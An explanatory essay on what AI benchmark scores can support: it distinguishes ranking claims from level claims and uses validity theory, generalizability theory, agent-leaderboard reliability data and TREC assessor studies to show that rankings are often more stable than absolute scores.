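# Ranking Models and Measuring Real-World Capability: Two Goals for AI Benchmarks

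## What a benchmark score can be asked to show

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) models, made up of a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. The score is often the percentage of tasks a model solved, and a leaderboard ranks the models by score. Researchers use benchmarks to compare methods, companies put the scores in product announcements, and policy analysts use them to help judge how risky a model is.

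Benchmarking took its modern form in the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had spent years funding machine translation and computer vision research that promised a lot, and it wanted to know whether the work was making progress. It introduced the Common Task Framework, in which everyone worked on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and every system was then tested on examples its developers had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four parts of this type of benchmark: a problem to solve, a dataset split into training and test portions, a scoring rule, and a public leaderboard. A famous example is MNIST, which tests whether a model can recognise handwritten digits. Current methods get about 99.87% of them right. Tests for large language models usually leave out the training portion, since developers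 train on text from elsewhere. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, add a social condition to their definition, under which the data and the metric become a benchmark when a research community adopts them as its shared way to compare methods.

The original purpose of benchmarks was to compare models. People now also read the scores as evidence of what a model can do, or how dangerous it is, outside the test. But a score may establish which of two models is better without showing what the better one can do.

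### Order and level

An ordering claim ranks one model above another without indicating how good either is. A level claim interprets the score itself, for example as evidence that a model is above a threshold or can handle a junior programmer's work.

Suppose four models take a test and later take another with new questions of the same kind. The numbers here are invented.

| Model | First test | Fresh test |
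|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 |
| B | 85 | 74 |
| C | 80 | 70 |
| D | 75 | 66 |

On both tests, A scores highest, followed by B, C and D. But if the pass mark is 75, all four models pass the first test, D with exactly 75, and only A passes the second. The models and the pass mark are the same, but the second test's questions are slightly harder. Anyone who had used the first test to claim that B, C and D met the threshold would have to retract that claim or explain why the first test was the right one for setting the threshold.

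Such an explanation might exist. If models that scored above 75 on the first test went on to resolve most of a company's support requests, the pass mark would be meaningful for that work, but the fresh test would need its own pass mark. A mapping is a rule, stated with its error, that turns a benchmark score into a real-world quantity. Claiming that model A beats model B on tests of this kind doesn't require a mapping.

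### Measuring agreement between two rankings

With more models, an order seldom survives whole, and evaluators need a way to express partial agreement. A common choice is Kendall's tau. Take five models that finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one test and B, C, A, D, E on another. Five models form 10 pairs. Model A has dropped behind both B and C, so 2 pairs have swapped and the other 8 agree. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of swapped pairs, divided by all pairs:

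tau = (8 − 2) / 10 = 0.6

The value runs from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, through 0, when they are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. Agreeing and swapped pairs together make up the whole, so the share of swapped pairs is (1 − tau)/2, which here is 0.2. A tau of 0.6 may sound mediocre, but it means that a pair of models picked at random keeps its order four times out of five. (Tied scores need a modified formula.)

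Tau gives every pair the same weight. Compared with the order A, B, C, D, E, the orders A, C, B, E, D and B, C, A, D, E each reverse two pairs and yield a tau of 0.6, but the winner, A, stays first in one and falls to third in the other. A buyer who wants the single best model should therefore check the top of the list as well as tau. Tau also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between models. In the four-model example, tau is exactly 1 even though three models went from passing to failing.

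### Similar tests and the world

Anyone who interprets a score generalises beyond the tasks the model attempted, to a lesser or greater extent. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the examinations body Cambridge Assessment, explains the measurement theorist Michael Kane's distinction between the tasks that the test might reasonably have contained, which he calls the "universe of generalisation", and the wider domain that employers or universities care about. Claims about either can concern the order of models or their level, which gives four kinds of claim.

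| | On similar tests | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| Order | A would beat B again on fresh tasks of the same kind | A will do the job better than B |
| Level | A would again score about 90 | A can do the job, or is too weak to do a given kind of harm |

The least demanding claim a benchmark score can support is that models would rank in the same order on similar tests. The evidence for this claim is ranking reliability, the degree to which models keep their order when the test is repeated with other tasks or another evaluation setup. The evaluation setup is everything around the model that can change its score: the prompt, the answer format, the scoring code, the computing budget, and the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and turns its output into actions. An evaluator can check ranking reliability entirely in the laboratory, and a change that lowers all the scores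 by a similar amount does not reduce it.

Showing how capable or risky a model is in the real world is the most demanding use of a benchmark score. It requires real-world validity, the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score this way, and someone has to collect that evidence outside the test.

Success on similar tests does not guarantee success on different tasks. Suppose that the developers of model A drilled it on short programming puzzles and the developers of model B did not. A may win every puzzle test while B is better at maintaining a large program for a year. The ranking is then stable but wrong about the work that matters. A's score can also be stable, say 90 on new puzzles this month and next, without showing how useful A would be in an office.

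Sometimes, though, the order of models is harder to establish than how well they perform. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 submitted models tried to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, using years of survey data on their families. A model scored 1 for perfect predictions and 0 if it did no better than the average of the training data. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. When researchers redrew the test set at random from the evaluation data, the top-ranked model for school grades changed in more than half of the draws. Researchers could therefore say confidently that all the models had predicted poorly, but not which one was best. Precise scores would have settled the order too, but these scores were rough and close together, and a ranking is easy to establish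 only when the models differ by more than the noise in the test.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement specialists distinguish between reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result or the same ranking. Validity concerns what people conclude from the result. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) cites the joint standards of three American professional associations for education research, psychology and educational measurement, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use.

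A test can be reliable even when the usual conclusion from its scores is wrong. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the psychologist Samuel Messick names two threats. A test may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, the ability or tendency it is meant to measure, or its scores may also reflect something else. A history exam written in difficult prose partly measures reading, so weak readers will get low history marks each time they sit it. Messick describes this contamination as "excess reliable variance". Because the error repeats, retesting doesn't expose it. Contamination can also raise scores, as when some test takers already know the passage in a reading test or a language model was trained on the benchmark's questions.

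Messick adds, however, that the reading component does not contaminate the score if the only aim is to predict a criterion and success on that criterion takes reading skill as well as knowledge of history. A criterion is the real-world result against which people check a score. The history exam is a poor measure of historical knowledge but perhaps a good predictor of who will do well as an archivist.

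Messick holds that validity is "not a property of the test" but of the meaning people give its scores. A coding benchmark is neither valid nor invalid in itself, because its scores may strongly support the claim that model A beats model B at short puzzles, lend some support to the claim that A is the better programmer, and lend almost none to the claim that A can run a project unsupervised. Messick (1990), in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use*, therefore calls validity "a matter of degree, not all or none". Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure in which an evaluator writes down the claim, lists the inferences and assumptions that lead to it from the test responses, and asks how plausible each one is.

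Some theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the test itself. They might call a test valid, for instance, if the attribute it targets causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two views are compatible, because someone can believe that causation makes a measurement valid and still need Kane's procedure to find out whether a given conclusion is justified. That seems right for leaderboard users, since a test could measure puzzle-solving accurately and a manager could still draw a bad conclusion from it about whom or what to put in charge of a project.

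### From a score to a decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply Kane's procedure to machine learning. In their schema, M(F) ∧ A → I, the measurements M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, imply an inference I. More ambitious inferences require more assumptions.

Generalization comes first. A model's empirical error is its average error over the n examples in the test set,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

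where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to example i, yᵢ is the correct answer and ℓ is the rule that scores the difference. The quantity of interest is the expected error, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], the average over the whole population from which the examples came. The empirical error is a fair estimate of it if the model did not depend on the test data, if the examples are independent draws from one population, and if there are enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions can suffice, usually at the price of a wider margin of error.

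Extrapolation uses results on this benchmark to draw conclusions about other benchmarks for the same kind of task. It requires that performance hold up across related problems and data, and that scores under one metric be informative about scores under another. The ranking of models can carry over to a new benchmark even when their scores do not. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points while the ranking of models held.

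Conceptualization is the step from benchmarks to the task itself, such as from ImageNet to image classification in general. It requires a problem that captures what matters about the task, data that represent its categories, and a metric that reflects doing it well. More data alone cannot establish that these conditions hold, because much of the case for them rests on argument. ImageNet's contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a model's five guesses. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan earn full credit. A model that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, Irish terrier, mailbox and street sign for a dog sitting in a street gets no credit, though its guesses plainly describe the picture better.

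Deciding what to do with a score requires a different kind of premise. Suppose an energy company uses benchmark scores to pick a weather model for planning how much backup power to hold. It needs a decision rule that reflects the consequences of each kind of mistake. The rule should also be fair to the groups it affects and avoid harmful side effects on the wider system. A sound interpretation of a score is not enough to justify acting on it, and may still be correct when the score is used badly.

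Freiesleben and Zezulka add a further step, predictability, for claims about the limits of what any model could predict, which some sociologists wanted to draw from the Fragile Families results. They compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, an image borrowed from Kane, because the failure of one is enough to defeat the claim. Their summary of the steps allows for either "error" or "rank", so a claim about how models rank outside the benchmark needs the same steps as a claim about their error rates, though it requires less of each. For ImageNet, they conclude that the evidence supports reading the scores as a ranking of models on image classification much better than as error rates.

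### Older forms of the distinction

Educational testers had much the same argument about testing people in the 1960s. The psychologist Robert Glaser separated norm-referenced measures, which compare test takers with one another, from criterion-referenced measures, which compare a performance with a description of what the test taker should be able to do. Fulcher and Svalberg (2013), in *Limited aspects of reality*, quote Glaser's 1963 contrast between "a relative standard" and "an absolute standard of quality". They add that a norm-referenced test has to spread test takers out, whereas everyone may succeed on a criterion-referenced test.

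James Popham, an early promoter of the idea, tells its history in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees. Comparing them with one another worked well because the air force had a limited number of places and wanted the best candidates. Later, Glaser worked on a teaching method so effective that nearly all the students finished close to full marks. Ranking them was now pointless, but it was still useful to check whether they had learned the material. AI benchmarks reach the same point when they saturate, which means the best models score too close together, or too near the maximum, to be told apart. Popham also insists, much as Messick does, that no test is norm-referenced or criterion-referenced in itself. A school district can use a mathematics test to see which skills each pupil has mastered and, a few years later,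 use the same test to compare pupils with their predecessors.

The word "criterion" then caused confusion. Glass (1976), in *Standards and Criteria*, reports that Glaser used it in the old psychometric sense, to mean the real behaviour that a test should predict, such as an employee's speed and accuracy at a cash register. By the mid-1970s most people took it to mean a pass mark, and Popham concedes that Glaser's essay was ambiguous on the point. Glass thought that most pass marks were arbitrary, and he illustrated this with two reading-test items that addressed the same narrow skill, recognising a word spelled with "ir". Among second-grade pupils, 88% picked out "girl" from its alternatives but only 56% picked out "firm". A standard of eight out of ten would therefore be much easier to meet on a test full of items like the first than on a test full of items like the second. The pass mark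 of 75 in the invented example has the same problem.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by the changes that leave them intact, which determine what arithmetic a score permits. The hardness of minerals forms an ordinal scale, which survives any relabelling that preserves the order. Temperature in Centigrade forms an interval scale, on which equal differences mean equal amounts, and only a conversion of the form x′ = ax + b, like the one to Fahrenheit, keeps that property. As a count of solved tasks, a benchmark score permits any arithmetic. As a measure of ability, it is ordinal until somebody shows that its steps are equal, and the step from 85 to 90 may well be larger than the step from 75 to 80 if only the hardest questions remain. Kendall's tau requires only order. Even equal steps would not support a level claim, just as a cook cannot learn from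 an accurate thermometer alone what temperature makes chicken safe to eat. Almost fifty years after Stevens's paper, Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who used his scheme to choose statistical methods ignored both the early objections and decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens himself allowed that averaging ordinal scores often leads to fruitful results.

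In 1967 the philosopher Michael Scriven distinguished formative evaluation, which helps people improve something while they are developing it, from summative evaluation, which judges at the end whether it works. In *Die Methodologie der Evaluation*, the German edition of the essay, he presents these as roles that an evaluation can play and discusses comparative and non-comparative evaluation in a separate section. The separation is useful because some summative judgements, such as a firm's choice of which of three models to buy, may need only an ordering claim.

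### Compass and certificate

These older ideas returned to the AI debate in 2026. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo, a computer scientist at Stanford, describes a stalemate between a policy researcher who says that benchmarks are broken and a machine-learning researcher who answers that the field would have no guidance without them. Koyejo thinks both are right, but about different uses of a score. A benchmark used as a compass has to point developers towards better models, while one used as a certificate has to justify trust in a particular model at a particular level. Koyejo also asks whether the person acting on the score is on the team that builds the model or outside it. In Koyejo's view, the real failure is migration, which happens when people take a score produced for one use and apply it to another without new evidence.

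A benchmark can also fail to rank models reliably. Some developers may train towards the test more than others, models may score points without doing the task, and saturation may erase the differences between their scores. Koyejo therefore treats a stable ranking as something to demonstrate for each benchmark, though with different evidence from that needed to certify real-world capability.

The argument for keeping the uses separate rests largely on who is harmed by a mistake. A developer who follows a misleading score wastes a training run. When a model passes a threshold it should have failed, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. A company can reduce this risk by running a pilot before it commits. Regulators have less room to experiment, and the firms they regulate will optimise against whatever test the rule specifies. Regulators therefore have the greatest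 need for certificate-grade evidence. Koyejo says such certificates exist for medical devices and aviation but mostly do not exist yet for open-ended AI systems.

Interviews with practitioners show a similar split. In September 2024, Hardy and colleagues spoke to 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks or decided against using them: eight in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. All used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as an absolute signal. In research, a higher score was often enough, and one interviewee said that a paper whose method does not beat the benchmark will not get published. People in product and policy wanted more evidence before acting, and one software developer said they had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark.

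Low scores were more likely to disqualify a model than high scores were to qualify one, and a research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. That makes sense if a benchmark covers only part of what a job requires, since failing that part counts against a model, but a model that passes may still fail at the rest. The sample is small and heavily male, with few people who had rejected benchmarks outright, and the findings rely on people's own accounts of what they do. They are decent evidence that practitioners distinguish how models rank from how capable they are, but they don't show whether the rankings practitioners rely on are correct.

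An engineer in the study, who builds industry-specific benchmarks, described a legal test on which all the models score between 70 and 80%. Whether that is good enough depends on the work, which may tolerate that error rate or require 95 or 99% accuracy. Knowing how people do on the same test would also help, because if they score only 60%, the models are doing very well. But a human score would only add another entry to the ranking, and a law firm would still have to find out how performance on those questions relates to its own cases.

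## Why the same scores can rank models reliably and still be unreliable as numbers

The invented models A to D all lost points on the harder test and kept their order. How often real models do the same depends on how much of the variation in scores comes from the models and how much from the test. Generalizability theory is a set of statistical methods for separating the two. The psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and Robert Brennan published an extended modern treatment in 2001. Older test theory described a score as a true value plus a single random error term, which Cronbach's group split up according to where the error came from.

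*Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 1992) explains the method with an invented writing exam in which several raters mark each student's essays on several topics. Topics and raters are called facets, sets of conditions that the examiner could have swapped for others of the same kind. A student's universe score is the average mark they would get over every acceptable topic and rater. A G study estimates how much each facet adds to the variation in marks, and a D study uses those estimates to project how reliable an exam with any given number of topics and raters would be. With three topics and two raters, Brennan's exam has a reliability of 0.74 for comparing students and 0.68 for the marks themselves.

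The same method works for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The model replaces the student, the tasks replace the essay topics, and the scaffold roughly replaces the rater.

### What cancels in a comparison

Suppose a model attempts one task through one scaffold and scores 1 for success or 0 for failure. The theory treats that result as a sum:

score = average + M + T + S + MT + MS + TS + e

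M is how far the model is above or below the average model. T is how easy the task is for models in general, and S is how much the scaffold helps models in general. The paired letters are interactions. MT is the model's particular strength or weakness on this task, MS is how well the model works with this scaffold, and TS is how well the scaffold suits the task, whichever model is used. The residual, e, is luck and anything else left over.

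When two models attempt the same task through the same scaffold, T, S and TS have the same value in both scores, so subtracting one score from the other removes them. For example, a task that is hard for every model lowers both scores without changing the gap between them. That gap combines the difference in M, which the evaluator wants, with the differences in MT, MS and e, which can put the wrong model ahead. But someone who wants to know whether a model would score 70 has no second score to subtract, so every term remains in the result.

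S cancels only if both models were tested under the same conditions. If one ran in a helpful scaffold and the other in a poor one, S does not cancel and can determine which model ranks higher.

### Relative and absolute reliability

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to agent leaderboards. (The lead author is Michael Hardy, not the Hardy of the 2024 interviews, though Koyejo is a co-author.) It uses two coefficients, both calculated from the variance of each term, written σ²(M), σ²(T) and so on, which measures how much that term differs from one model, task or scaffold to another. Averaging over nₜ tasks divides the variances that involve tasks by nₜ, and averaging over nₛ scaffolds divides those that involve scaffolds by nₛ. A variance that involves both is divided by nₜ × nₛ.

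Relative reliability concerns the order of the models:

Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MT)/nₜ + σ²(MS)/nₛ + σ²(e)/(nₜnₛ)]

Absolute reliability, also called dependability, concerns the scores themselves:

Φ = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + (σ²(T) + σ²(MT))/nₜ + (σ²(S) + σ²(MS))/nₛ + (σ²(TS) + σ²(e))/(nₜnₛ)]

Eρ² and Φ are each the share of variation that reflects lasting differences between models, and both range from 0 to 1. They have the same numerator, but the denominator of Φ also includes σ²(T)/nₜ, σ²(S)/nₛ and σ²(TS)/(nₜnₛ), which cancel when models are compared. Variances are never negative, so Φ can never exceed Eρ². The two are equal only if every task is equally hard, every scaffold is equally helpful, and no scaffold suits some tasks better than others.

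A level claim therefore needs Φ. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' answers, recommends Φ for pass marks and for comparing studies that used different prompts.

Here is an invented example with 100 tasks and one scaffold.

| Source of variation | Variance | Divided by | Error in the ranking | Error in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
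| Task (T) | 0.060 | 100 | cancels | 0.0006 |
| Scaffold (S) | 0.010 | 1 | cancels | 0.0100 |
| Task-scaffold (TS) | 0 | 100 | cancels | 0 |
| Model-task (MT) | 0.030 | 100 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Model-scaffold (MS) | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Residual (e) | 0.120 | 100 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Total error | | | 0.0025 | 0.0131 |

The variance between models is 0.010, so Eρ² = 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0025) = 0.80 and Φ = 0.010/(0.010 + 0.0131) = 0.43. Square roots convert these variances to points on a 100-point scale. A typical model is 10 points from the average, with a typical error of 5 points in its position relative to the other models and more than 11 points in its score.

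A relative reliability of 0.80 means that if two evaluators each drew 100 fresh tasks and a fresh scaffold, their scores for the same models would correlate at about 0.80. If the scores follow a bell curve, that corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.59, so roughly one pair of models in five would swap places. (This describes the whole set of models. Whether one particular model really beats another depends on the gap between them.)

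Changing the design affects the two coefficients differently.

| Design | Relative reliability | Φ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one scaffold | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| Unlimited tasks, one scaffold | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 100 tasks, four scaffolds | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Even an unlimited number of tasks would barely raise Φ, because most of the error in the score comes from the choice of scaffold, and every new task goes through the same scaffold. Using four scaffolds raises Φ a great deal. Running 400 tasks through one scaffold would take as many runs as the last design but leave Φ at 0.46.

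### A low Φ can also come from similar models

Both coefficients compare the error with the spread of the models, so they depend on which models are tested. If the models in the example were twice as far apart, the variance between them would be 0.040 and Φ would rise from 0.43 to 0.75, though the error in each score would still be 11 points. A set of nearly identical models would have a low Φ even on a very precise test. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, warns that the coefficients almost always need the error variances alongside them. For a level claim, the error in points is usually more useful, since a buyer who needs to know whether a model solves 90% of tasks doesn't need to know how much the other models differ.

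The position of the pass mark matters too. Brennan gives a version of Φ for a pass mark λ, where μ is the average score of all the models:

Φ(λ) = [σ²(M) + (μ − λ)²] / [σ²(M) + (μ − λ)² + error in the score]

When the pass mark equals the average, this equals Φ, or 0.43 in the example. When the pass mark is 30 points from the average, the result is 0.88, because an error of 11 points will seldom move a model across the pass mark. An evaluator may therefore be able to say with confidence that today's models are far below some level long before anyone can determine their exact scores.

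### Ranking models and ranking systems

Hardy and colleagues analysed 30,859 runs on 22 agent benchmarks. Of these runs, 29,923 came from the nine benchmarks of Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). The HAL data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort setting of a model separately. The researchers checked one of their findings on the other 13 benchmarks, which came from the Harbor Index, a collection of hard tasks taken from many agent benchmarks.

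A system is a model together with a particular scaffold. A company that buys a finished coding agent gets both, so it doesn't matter which part is responsible for the score. S and MS are then part of what the company wants to measure, and only the choice of tasks causes error. In the invented example, the signal rises from 0.010 to 0.021 and the ranking error falls to 0.0015, which gives a reliability of 0.93 for systems, compared with 0.80 for models. Even Φ reaches 0.91, since the scaffold no longer counts as error. But someone who plans to put the model into a different scaffold can't use these figures.

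The HAL results show the same contrast much more strongly. The last column gives the projected results if each benchmark had unlimited tasks of the same kind.

| Benchmark and type of work | Tasks | Reliability of system ranking | Reliability of model ranking | Model ranking, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing published results) | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
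| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (fixing software) | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web (using live websites) | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

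All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with reliabilities of 0.935 to 0.994, but their reliabilities for ranking the underlying models range from 0.148 to 0.841. If one system beats another on Online-Mind2Web, a reader can be fairly confident that it would win again on similar tasks, but has almost no evidence that its underlying model is better. Under the bell-curve assumption used above, a reliability of 0.148 means that two repetitions with new tasks and scaffolds would rank nearly half the pairs of models in opposite orders.

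Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, their estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). The exact values are uncertain, but the difference between the two benchmarks is probably real. Scaffolds also affected which tasks the models solved. The researchers estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. A scaffold can help on some tasks and hurt on others while leaving the total score about the same.

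### What more tasks cannot fix

As the number of tasks grows, every term divided by nₜ shrinks towards zero, and relative reliability approaches a ceiling:

σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(MS)/nₛ]

In the HAL data, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline, and by 0.005 on Online-Mind2Web. Any further increase would have to come from more scaffolds. The size of a benchmark is also a poor guide to how reliably it ranks models. CORE-Bench Hard has the highest reliability with 45 tasks, while USACO has 307 tasks and a reliability of 0.375.

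Fewer marks can sometimes give a more reliable score. Brennan describes a Californian science assessment in which raters marked pupils' work on practical tasks. Five tasks and three raters gave 15 marks per pupil and a Φ of 0.70. Ten tasks and one rater would give only 10 marks but a Φ of 0.80. The raters agreed closely, but pupils who did well on one task often did badly on the next, so adding tasks improved reliability more than adding raters. More measurements help if they vary the source of the error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends finding where the variance is with a small pilot study that covers the factors that will vary in actual use.

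### Pooling benchmarks

The benchmark itself can be a facet. Some models are better at web browsing than at scientific programming, and if the claim is about agent tasks in general, a model's unusual strength on one benchmark counts as error. Adding tasks from that benchmark doesn't reduce this error, but spreading the tasks over several benchmarks averages it out. Hardy and colleagues project that, with the same total number of tasks, using all nine HAL benchmarks instead of one raises the reliability of the model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. The Harbor Index data show the same pattern. *AI Cartography* (2026) applies this reasoning to a ranking by average score on six benchmarks, and counts any tendency of models to do better on some benchmarks than on others as error.

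Some sets of benchmarks rank models less reliably than others. When Hardy and colleagues left out CORE-Bench Hard, reliability fell more than when they left out any other benchmark, because CORE-Bench Hard separates the models unusually well. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar analysis of five models on four safety benchmarks with four scaffolds. The estimated relative reliability was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking might be useless or very good. About 59% of the variance came from models doing well on some of the benchmarks and badly on others. With eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks, the projected reliability would still be only 0.51.

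A pooled ranking should also agree with tests that played no part in it. Hardy and colleagues compared their estimates of model strength, which adjust for scaffolds, tasks and benchmarks, with results on four outside benchmarks. Before each comparison, they removed any HAL benchmark that overlapped with the outside one. Kendall's tau was 0.71 for BFCL v4, a test of calling software functions, 0.77 for the full SWE-bench Verified, 0.81 for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and 0.87 for τ²-bench Core, a customer-service test. The average was 0.79, which means the two rankings ordered about one pair of models in ten differently. A simple average of the HAL scores reached only 0.46, or about one pair in four.

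The adjusted ranking came out ahead on all four outside benchmarks, which is encouraging, but three of the comparisons involve only six or seven models. The intervals are wide, running from 0.15 to 0.93 for BFCL and from 0.38 to 0.98 for τ²-bench Core. On all four benchmarks, the interval for the method's estimated advantage over the simple average included zero.

### How unreliable are the scores?

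In an appendix, Hardy and colleagues estimate Φ for the nine HAL benchmarks. Φ is lower than relative reliability on all nine, and on several it stays near zero however many tasks they add. They conclude that the data contain too little signal for any reliable absolute scoring.

This is partly because little of the variation in scores comes from the models. In the pooled analysis, lasting differences between models accounted for about 3% of the variation, compared with 33% for the difficulty of individual tasks and 26% for differences between benchmarks. The task and benchmark effects cancel out when models are compared on the same test, but they affect any score interpreted on its own.

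The near-zero values need some caution, though, and the researchers themselves call this analysis illustrative. They computed Φ from raw passes and failures, whereas their main results use log-odds, a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The values of Φ are therefore not directly comparable with the 0.148 to 0.841 for model rankings. (The appendix compares Φ with relative reliability on the raw scale.)

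The estimates of scaffold variance are a bigger problem. Each HAL benchmark used only two or three scaffolds, which is very little evidence about how much scaffolds differ in general. On GAIA, scaffolds account for 47% of the variance under the Bayesian method behind the Φ results, but 4% under a conventional fit to the same data. A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible, and data from two scaffolds can do little to correct it. The prior here readily allows standard deviations of 2.5 or more, although scores between 0 and 1 can't have one above 0.5. With GAIA's 165 tasks and two scaffolds, Φ is roughly 0.07 using the Bayesian estimates and 0.36 using the conventional ones. Relative reliability is about 0.49 either way, since its formula doesn't include the general effect of scaffolds.

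The near-zero figures are probably too low, but even 0.36 would be weak support for a claim about score levels. The two estimates also disagree, which shows how little we can learn about those levels from two scaffolds. We can be much more confident that Φ is lower than relative reliability, because this follows from the algebra whenever tasks differ in difficulty or scaffolds differ in quality.

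The evidence for the model rankings also has gaps. Only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on just one. USACO has 13 models and 14 combinations of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and the benchmark's figure of 0.375 for models depends heavily on assumptions. Developers often build scaffolds for a particular benchmark, so these scaffolds may not represent the ones people will use later. The results also apply only to the models in the data. A benchmark that fails to separate today's leading models might have reliably ranked an older, more varied group.

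### Why a high Φ would not establish real-world validity

Even if an evaluator solved all these problems and reported a Φ of 0.95 for a test of short programming puzzles, Φ would cover only the conditions the evaluator sampled. The formula would therefore have no variance term for how a model's performance changes between the puzzles and a job such as maintaining a large program.

An evaluator can raise reliability by narrowing the claim. In the invented example, if everyone agrees to use one official scaffold and the claim is only about how models rank in it, a model's fit with that scaffold counts as signal. Relative reliability then rises from 0.80 to 0.88, though neither the test nor the models have changed. For a user with another scaffold, the evidence is as weak as before. The squared correlation between models' true standing in the official scaffold and their standing across scaffolds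 in general is 0.010/0.011, or 0.91, and multiplying 0.88 by 0.91 gives 0.80 again. Testers call this the reliability-validity paradox, because standardising a test can make it more reliable but less informative about anything outside it. Brennan credits this explanation to Kane, who treated the narrow set of conditions as a matter of reliability and the broad set as a matter of validity.

Brennan's reanalysis of a blood pressure study illustrates a similar point. Researchers measured 40 people three times each in a laboratory, at home and at work. For systolic pressure, the higher of the two standard numbers, a single laboratory reading had a Φ of 0.84, while a single home reading had a Φ of 0.38. The laboratory figure means that another reading there on the same day would be much the same. A doctor would have to compare laboratory readings with home readings to learn how well they indicate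 a patient's blood pressure at home.

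## When a ranking carries over from one test to another

Generalizability theory estimates how well a ranking would repeat on more tasks of the kind an evaluator sampled. Researchers have to give two different tests to the same systems to find out whether the ranking holds on both. They have done this for decades, first with search engines and later with image classifiers, and have mostly found that scores change a lot while the order changes little. The order is much less stable for language models, largely because developers prepare them for particular tests to different degrees.

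### Search systems and the people who mark them

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on a shared collection of documents. Human assessors decide which documents are relevant to each topic, and a system scores well if it lists those documents near the top. Assessors often disagree, so a system's score depends partly on who judged the documents.

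Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, tested whether this disagreement also undermines comparisons between systems. According to NIST, the study used three independent sets of judgments for each of 48 topics. Voorhees ranked the systems under different combinations of these judgments and measured how well the rankings agreed.

The assessors often disagreed about which documents were relevant. *Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), a report on a test collection that students marked, gives the figures from Voorhees's study. All the assessors agreed on only 30 to 49% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. On average, an assessor rejected between 18 and 40% of the documents that another had called relevant. A search system that satisfied one person completely could therefore get a mediocre score from someone else.

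The rankings hardly changed, though. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide about the experiment, gives an average Kendall's tau of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of judgments, which means about 3% of pairs of systems swapped places. Another NIST presentation lists similar results for other queries, scoring measures and groups of assessors.

NIST later ran the same kind of check on question answering. Its researchers mixed the opinions of individual judges to create about 100,000 alternative sets of judgments, according to NIST's *Judgment Sets (“Qrels”)*. NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings* reports an average tau of 0.963 in a sample of 1,000 of these sets. Agreement with the adjudicated judgments, the gold standard, was 0.956.

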